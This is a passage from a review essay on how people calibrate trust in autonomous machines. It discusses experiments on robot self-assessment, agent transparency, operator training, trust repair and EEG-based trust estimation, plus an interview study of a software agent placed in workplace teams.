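Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The students mostly compared the robot's verdict with what they could see. Their trust averaged about 4 out of 5 when the robot called a run-down street full of angry people threatening, or a tidy and quiet one safe. It fell to about 2.5 when the verdict contradicted the scene. This was partly sensible, but a robot with good sensors is most useful when it finds something a person can't see. The students did give physical evidence slightly more credit when it pointed to a threat in a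 scene that looked safe.

Operators' attitudes, measured before the task, correlated more closely with their trust during it in one group than in the other. The table shows the correlations.

| Attitude before the task | Correlation with trust: physical reasons | Correlation with trust: psychological reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to rely on robots | +0.07 | +0.44 |
| Confident in robots' judgements about people | −0.10 | +0.42 |
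| Confident in robots' physical measurements | +0.11 | +0.45 |
| Dislikes interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant for the first three attitudes but not for the last. Lin and colleagues think the psychological messages led students to see the robot as a human-like team-mate, so that their trust depended on how they felt about robots in that role.

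The third row of the table does not fit that explanation well. If it were right, confidence in robots' physical measurements should have mattered most when the robot reported them, but it mattered more when the robot reported emotions. A simpler explanation is that most people can see why explosive residue suggests danger, whereas few know how well a sensor could detect hostility from someone's breathing. Students who could not assess the evidence may have relied on their general opinion of robots.

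Two operators could receive the same verdict from the same machine and rely on it differently because of opinions they already held. Nobody told the students whether the robot had been right, so they could not correct those opinions. An operator who saw the results of each search could gradually learn to judge the machine by its record rather than her first impressions, if its failures came to light.

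### A software agent joins real teams

This evidence suggests that working with autonomous machines makes some social demands on people, though fewer than the word "team-mate" implies. The operator has to infer the machine's intent, meaning which goals and risks it will favour. People and machines have to choose when to communicate, because information helps only if it arrives in time and doesn't interrupt something more important. People also have to settle who is responsible for each decision before anything goes wrong. None of the experiments shows that a machine must seem kind or human to meet these demands.

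All of these problems appeared when a large technology company introduced a software agent to more than 20 of its teams. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people, mostly software engineers, from 11 teams. They had used the agent for between a week and five months. It could read shared documents, join group chats, report software bugs and arrange meetings, often without being asked. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a team-mate. Some of the developers co-wrote the paper, but separate researchers carried out the interviews.

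Users disagreed about what to call the agent. One team gave it a name and female pronouns. A user on another team said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Others compared it to a talkative intern, a failing apprentice or a puppy. When a manager publicly told the agent to stop talking, it sent him a private message asking him to give such feedback in private. One colleague was impressed and concluded that the agent had feelings, but its developers had asked for a social manner, so the message was not evidence of feelings.

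People found it hard to understand how the agent worked. One user told it to respond less often and it agreed, but she could not see what had changed in its memory, if anything had. Its poor timing was a more visible problem. The agent mistook lively discussions for disagreements and offered to arrange meetings, which people then had to decline. It once left a batch of mistaken comments on a team's documents, which wasted many developers' time the next morning. At other times its timing was good. It suggested moving a long exchange out of a busy chat, and it found a design document that had been lost in a conversation for a month, which a manager then approved.

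It became unclear who was directing the agent and what the agent was responsible for. One user compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Another noticed that when the agent responded to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and stayed out of the conversation. The agent was not helping, so the person who had asked was worse off than if it had stayed silent.

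Many interviewees wanted the agent to earn its independence as a new employee would, by doing simple jobs well before taking on harder ones. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teams, finds a similar preference. People's early acceptance of an AI often peaks when they share responsibility with it, and drops when they hear that it will do too much of the job. Seeing it perform well and being able to override it can make that drop smaller.

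The agent's uneven abilities made it harder for it to earn independence. One user found it very good at debugging software and very bad at social norms, a combination rare in human colleagues. Its success at one kind of task was therefore a poor guide to how it would do at another. Similarly, if a search aircraft had flown a fixed route perfectly a hundred times, its operator would know a lot about how well it flies but almost nothing about how well it chooses which valleys to search.

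The study by Qadri and colleagues has an advantage over most of the experiments because the machine was real, the teams had their own history and the work mattered to them. But the agent had no body and put nobody in physical danger. People could usually delete its mistakes or ignore it, whereas an operator cannot undo or ignore an aircraft crash. The researchers deliberately chose people with differing opinions, so the interviews do not show how common each opinion was. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone's trust matched what the agent could do.

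The interviews are therefore most useful as a source of problems to look for in robots. One of these, the false sign that help was coming, could do serious harm in a search. If an aircraft automatically acknowledges a ground team's call for assistance, the other teams may assume that someone is on the way. Researchers could test this in a training exercise by having the aircraft acknowledge only some calls and timing how long a person takes to respond to each call.

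## Do misjudged competence and misjudged autonomy need different remedies?

If misjudged competence and misjudged autonomy are distinct problems, a remedy for one should leave some of the other unsolved. This is the last of the three tests of distinctness. An operator of a search aircraft might misjudge its competence by trusting the camera too much at dusk, or misjudge its autonomy by failing to notice that it has replanned and left half a valley uncovered.

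| Remedy | Walker missed at dusk | Valley left half covered |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft reports how well it can detect people in this light | Should help | Should not help |
| The aircraft shows each change of route and the reason for it | Should not help | Should help |
| The aircraft waits for consent before leaving a valley | Should not help | Should help |

A remedy also has to improve more than trust. The evidence for it is stronger if operators accept the aircraft's good results and reject its bad ones, a sign that their trust is calibrated, or if the team performs better by finding more people.

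### Machines that report their own competence

The most direct remedy for misjudged competence is a machine that reports how well it is likely to do. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people recruited online. Participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid of obstacles, debris and craters. They could steer it or let it drive itself, switching at any time, or abandon the task. They lost their whole bonus for a task if the robot fell into a crater and three-fifths if they gave up. Each move by hand also cost them a little, so they earned more by relying on the robot when the route was safe.

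In some tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, software calculated the rating by simulating the journey 100 times and comparing the good outcomes with the bad. For the others, the software picked the rating at random.

The robot failed significantly fewer tasks with the calculated ratings than with no rating. Participants also abandoned more tasks when they saw a rating, which may explain some of the reduction in failures. They did more of the steering when the rating was bad or very bad. Questionnaire scores for trust in the robot's capability and reliability did not rise significantly. The ratings improved performance and changed how much participants relied on the robot without a clear change in trust, much as a confidence display did in the obstacle-course experiment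 by Desai and colleagues.

Unchanged average trust is not evidence against the remedy, because a rating that lowers trust before hard tasks and raises it before easy ones could leave the average the same. Conlon and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants judged the robot on how well it drove and ignored how well it assessed itself.

More seriously, people tended to follow the ratings whether or not they were accurate. In the earlier example, the aircraft finds 90% of its targets by day and 60% at dusk, while the operator finds 70% alone. An accurate report would lead her to search alone only at dusk, and the pair would find 80%. If the report reversed day and dusk, she would search alone by day and rely on the aircraft at dusk, and they would find only 65%.

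A machine's estimate of its own competence also depends on what its software takes into account. Some of the robots in the experiment made about half their moves at random. In the simulated journeys, each robot apparently followed its plan. If so, the calculated ratings were too optimistic for these robots. Similarly, an aircraft whose software cannot detect moisture in the camera would report high confidence in a blurred picture. Conlon and colleagues also warn that a rating given before a task can soon go out of date.

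Even a perfectly accurate competence rating would not prevent an operator from misjudging a robot's autonomy. An aircraft could correctly report a 90% chance of detecting anyone it flies over and still leave half the valley uncovered.

### A human face and a useful voice

Designers often try to influence trust by making a machine more human. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) tested whether human likeness helps by itself or only when it conveys something useful. Students looked at 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and identified each ship's type and heading, with spoken advice from a program called SAM. SAM was right about every ship in clear weather, half the ships in haze and none in fog.

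One group heard SAM speak in a monotone. A second group heard its voice rise and fall at random. A third heard its voice fall when the advice was right and rise, as if asking a question, on whichever part was wrong. Within each group, some students saw a humanoid robot's face on the screen and others saw a camera lens.

To measure calibration, the researchers compared how often students accepted SAM's good advice with how often they accepted its bad advice. A score of zero means students accepted both equally often, and a higher score means they were better at telling good advice from bad.

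| SAM's voice | Calibration score | Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) | Trust questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 2.06 | 4.99 | 4.55 |
| Random inflection | 2.16 | 4.97 | 4.90 |
| Informative inflection | 4.54 | 5.79 | 5.39 |

Students rated both inflected voices as more human than the monotone, but only the informative one improved calibration. The questionnaire scores gave almost no evidence of a difference in trust between the random and informative voices, even though students used the advice far more accurately with the informative one. The researchers measured which advice students accepted, which is not the same as how many ships they finally identified correctly.

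The informative voice was also unrealistically accurate, because it marked all of SAM's errors. A real program that could do this could usually avoid giving the wrong advice. And only the students who heard this voice had practised telling the two inflections apart. The experiment therefore shows how much operators could gain from knowing when a machine is wrong, but a real machine could rarely signal its errors so reliably.

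SAM's face made no detectable difference to trust, calibration or confidence. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because students who saw the face rated SAM as no more human than those who saw the lens. In a follow-up, 17 people who saw both pictures did rate the face as more human. Still, the result is consistent with an earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies, described by Carter and colleagues, in which a human-like face explained only about 2% of the variation in trust.

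They explain their results by treating trust as a person's confidence that they can predict the machine's errors. If they are right, misjudged competence and misjudged autonomy can both be remedied by information that helps the operator predict what will go wrong. But the operator would need different information for each, since a warning about fog would not help them predict a change of route. The researchers also suggest that predictability matters more than reliability for calibrating trust. Their experiment cannot establish this, because SAM was equally reliable in every group.

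### Showing what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known scheme for making an autonomous machine transparent has three levels, which follow the three parts of situation awareness: noticing, understanding and anticipating. A search aircraft that leaves a valley early might display:

- **Level 1, what it is doing:** it is leaving the east valley to search the north slope.
- **Level 2, why:** the light is fading, and the walker's last phone signal came from near the slope.
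- **Level 3, what it expects to happen:** it will cover the slope in 15 minutes, with a 60% chance of detecting anyone there.

The first two levels address misjudged autonomy because they let the operator see that the aircraft has changed its plan and judge whether the reason is good. The third level also addresses misjudged competence because it includes the chance of success. The scheme therefore combines two remedies that must be separate for the third test.

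*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) examined how three levels of transparency affected performance, trust and workload. Each participant worked at all three levels, playing an operator who sent several kinds of uninhabited vehicle on missions. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second. If the first plan is sometimes the worse one, this kind of choice can distinguish good calibration from mere compliance, because an operator who always accepts the first plan will make avoidable mistakes, however much she trusts the agent.

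Researchers have tested two interfaces that follow the three-level scheme, one for soldiers on foot working with a ground robot and the other for IMPACT, the US Air Force system in which an operator directs a group of vehicles by choosing a "play". *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that team performance rose with transparency and that participants calibrated their trust better. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much each kind of information contributed.

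Uncertainty seems to be the hardest thing to display well. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty information to an interface did not raise trust any further. A reminder that the machine may be wrong should sometimes lower trust, so this result does not mean the display failed. They also found that operators could benefit from greater transparency without reporting a higher workload. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that an interface for managing uninhabited vehicles seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, but that operators performed better and relied more on its key parts. Designers who judged the interface only by how usable it seemed might have removed information that helped operators.

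An explanation can also change what operators do without improving their judgement. In the route-planning experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, showing the planner's reasons doubled compliance and removed the link between compliance and trust. Whether this helps depends on how often the planner is right. If compliance rose from 40% to 80% for good and bad recommendations alike, operators would accept more good recommendations but reject fewer bad ones, so they would make more correct decisions only if more than half of the recommendations were good.

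| Good recommendations out of 100 | Correct decisions at 40% compliance | Correct decisions at 80% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44 | 68 |
| 40 | 52 | 44 |

In this example, the explanation helps with the better planner and hurts with the worse one, but the operator doesn't become better at telling good routes from bad in either case. An explanation improves calibration only if it persuades her more often when the route is good than when it is bad.

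A fair test of whether the two problems are distinct would show some operators only the aircraft's plan and reasons, show others only its chance of detecting people, and count partly searched valleys and missed walkers in each group. The problems would count as distinct if the plan display reduced only the partly searched valleys and the detection forecast reduced only the missed walkers. Pilots of uncrewed aircraft would be better participants than students because they already have checking habits, which a new display could help or disrupt.

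### Training people to coordinate or to expect failure

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) came closer to such a test in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, because they matched two remedies to two kinds of failure. They used the reconnaissance simulator in which McNeese and colleagues had studied trust in a synthetic pilot. Each of the 30 teams had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, and a hidden experimenter again played the software pilot. After training, each team flew five 40-minute missions.

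Ten teams had coordination training. In their practice mission, the pilot sent or asked for essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60, so that participants would pick up the habit of sharing it early. Ten other teams had calibration training. They read on slides that the pilot was "still in development", would make mistakes and needed persistence. During practice the pilot answered slowly, and a researcher prompted participants to resend the message. The last ten teams had only basic training.

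The researchers then made the equipment fail in some missions, for example by blanking a display or cutting a communication link. They also made the pilot fail, by having it misunderstand messages, fly at the wrong speed and height, or fly towards the enemy during a simulated cyber-attack. They expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, because team members would have to pass on missing readings. They expected calibration training to help with pilot failures, because participants would notice the mistake and keep trying to correct it.

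| Outcome, compared with basic training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Pilot failures overcome | More | No clear difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher | No clear difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
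| Longer trust questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Coordination training improved performance but did not clearly increase trust. Calibration training kept one measure of trust higher without improving performance, so an organisation that judged the two courses by asking "Do you trust the pilot?" would have chosen calibration training, the less useful course.

It is also doubtful that calibration training improved calibration. Johnson and colleagues attribute the steadier trust to realistic expectations, which kept participants from overreacting to failures. But the pilot failed so often that teams that trusted it less may have judged it correctly, like the crews that McNeese and colleagues studied. To settle this, the researchers would have needed to measure how much trust the pilot deserved.

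Calibration had little chance to help in this task anyway, because only the pilot could fly the aircraft and participants had to keep working with it or give up. An accurate idea of when the machine will fail is more useful to someone who can take over the controls or send a ground team instead. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about situations that offer more than one way to complete the task.

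The pilot's mistakes are called "autonomy failures", but most of them were failures of competence. A pilot that misunderstands a message is bad at its job, whether or not it is free to choose a route. The experiment therefore does not compare misjudged competence with misjudged autonomy, but it suggests that a habit of sharing information early can help people deal with a poor partner, even if they trust it no more than before.

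### Why apologies sometimes work

Training prepares people before a machine fails, while trust repair comes afterwards. Researchers who think of trust in autonomous machines as a relationship consider repair central, but the results are inconsistent. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) summarises a review by Esterwood and Robert that found no repair method consistently best. Apologies worked better soon after the failure, explanations worked less well when the failure was severe, and the effect of promises varied.

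One reason is that researchers measure success in different ways. Pak and Rovira note that most studies compare people's trust only after different repairs, without measuring it before and after the failure. Suppose an operator's trust is 80 out of 100, falls to 50 when the aircraft misses a walker, rises to 60 when the aircraft apologises, and is back at 52 an hour later. A second operator's trust also falls to 50 but, without an apology, stays there. A researcher who compares the two operators right after the apology will conclude that it worked, while one who compares them an hour later will find almost no effect. A researcher who compares the first operator's trust with its original level will conclude that the apology mostly failed.

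Experiments could also produce conflicting results because some expose each participant to several failures and repairs. Pak and Rovira expect repetition to strengthen an explanation but weaken an apology, which gives people nothing new to think about. If they are right, an apology could work better than an explanation in an experiment with one failure but worse in an experiment with five.

People also differ in how closely they attend to a trust repair, and averaging their responses would hide this. An operator talking to three ground teams by radio may notice only the aircraft's apology, while her colleague at a quiet desk follows the whole explanation of what went wrong. The studies that Pak and Rovira examined did not report participants' experience, ability or motivation.

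These predictions come from a general theory of persuasion, which Pak and Rovira used to reinterpret other researchers' published studies. The theory allows so many reasons for a failed trust repair that it could explain almost any result after the fact. Testing it requires experiments that vary timing, repetition and workload separately.

Successfully repairing trust can still leave an operator trusting the machine too much. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) illustrates the danger of overtrust with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car whose backup operator was streaming a television show. An explanation can both restore trust and improve calibration if the operator can learn from it when the same failure is likely to happen again. For example, "moisture dimmed the camera" gives her a reason to check the picture on the next wet evening, whereas an apology without an explanation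 changes only how she feels about the aircraft.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt propose that teams ask whether they have enough trust for their next task, instead of treating restored trust as the goal. They call this trust satisficing, after the term for settling on an option that is good enough. The amount of trust a team needs changes during a mission. It needs little in a slow rover mapping an empty building, and much more in a drone flying near civilians.

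When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or give a person more control so that less trust is required. If trust exceeds what the machine can do, the machine can warn people about its limits. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before the mission on when the machine's level of autonomy will change and who will be responsible for each decision.

Reducing autonomy can be better than repairing trust. Suppose a search aircraft chooses a safe route 80% of the time, and its operator knows this. The rescue service requires a success rate of at least 60% over an empty moor and 95% near a rescue helicopter. The operator's trust in the aircraft is sufficient over the moor, but not once a helicopter arrives. The aircraft has made no error that an apology could address, so she should choose the route herself until the helicopter leaves.

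A weakness of the proposal is that an operator's trust can meet the required level even when the aircraft's performance doesn't justify it. In the same example, an operator who wrongly expects a safe route 97% of the time has more than enough trust to let the aircraft fly near the helicopter. The required level therefore has to apply to the machine's real performance too. Webb and Hunt partly allow for this by including warnings that lower trust, but such warnings depend on someone, or some software, knowing how well the machine will do.

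Giving control back to a person is also risky, because the situations that require most trust are often the most difficult, and an operator who suddenly has to fly in one may have lost some of her skill, as Bainbridge warned. Agreeing on the change in advance tells her that it may come, but it doesn't keep her in practice. Webb and Hunt have not yet tested whether teams that follow their proposed framework perform better.

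Still, reducing autonomy is the clearest example of a remedy that corrects misjudged autonomy but not misjudged competence. If the aircraft must wait for consent before leaving a valley, the operator cannot wrongly assume that it stayed, unless she approves the change without reading it. She can also refuse a change that she understands but disagrees with, which a better display would not let her do. But waiting for consent does not improve the picture from a wet camera.

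This supports the claim that misjudged competence and misjudged autonomy differ. It gives much less support to the claim that autonomy differs from ordinary automation, because operators of older machines use the same remedy. British railway signallers, for example, limit their route-setting system's authority by stopping it from acting on one section of track. Displays of what a machine will do next also come from research on autopilots.

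### Estimating trust from brain signals

A team can manage trust during a mission only if it can gauge that trust. Webb and Hunt suggest watching for signs such as how often people override a robot or how closely they work with it. They describe an experiment in which 22 people each searched a large room with two robots. After communications failed, one participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most.

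Signs like these are ambiguous. An operator may override an aircraft because a ground team has just found the walker's glove, and an operator with no manual controls may keep relying on an aircraft she distrusts. Some researchers therefore hope to estimate trust more directly from the brain's electrical activity, recorded with electrodes on the scalp.

Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, tested whether trust in a robot could be estimated from brain signals. Ten students each wore a cap with 62 electrodes for about an hour while a simulated robot arm placed coloured cubes on a rack. The researchers varied the arm's accuracy between 90% and 30% without telling the students, who moved a slider between 0 and 1 whenever their trust changed. The researchers then built a separate statistical model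 for each student to estimate the slider's position from the brain signals.

The researchers compared models based on the strength of signals in different brain regions with models based on how closely those signals were synchronized across regions. With one set of regions, the synchronization models had smaller errors for all ten students. The improvement ranged from a few per cent for some students to more than half for one. That student's average error fell by about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the signal-strength model's average error must have been at least that large. Always guessing 0.5 would have been more accurate, so the largest improvement mainly reflects how poorly the older method performed for that student.

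The test was also easier than a real mission would be. Each model used 30 features of the brain signals, although one student had moved the slider only 66 times. The researchers built each model on a random 90% of a student's data and tested it on the other 10%, so a test moment could fall very close to moments used to build the model. An operator's model would have to work on a different day, with a different task, and while she was moving and talking. Blinking alone caused so much interference that the researchers discarded the lower frequencies. Webb and Hunt think teams that form in an emergency are unlikely to have such measurements.

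The experiment did not test whether the estimates could improve anyone's calibration or performance. Even a perfect estimate of the slider rating would only show how much the operator trusts the machine. Judging whether that is too much also requires an accurate estimate of the machine's competence, which the system could simply show her. A brain signal might help if she ignored that estimate, because the system could then repeat the warning or ask her to check.

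A single trust score would not show which remedy an operator needs. One operator might score 0.4 because she doubts the camera, and another because she expects the aircraft to leave the valley without telling her. The first needs the camera's detection rates in the current light, and the second needs to see the aircraft's route. Asking operators about their doubts would distinguish the two cases and would be quicker than fitting 62 electrodes.
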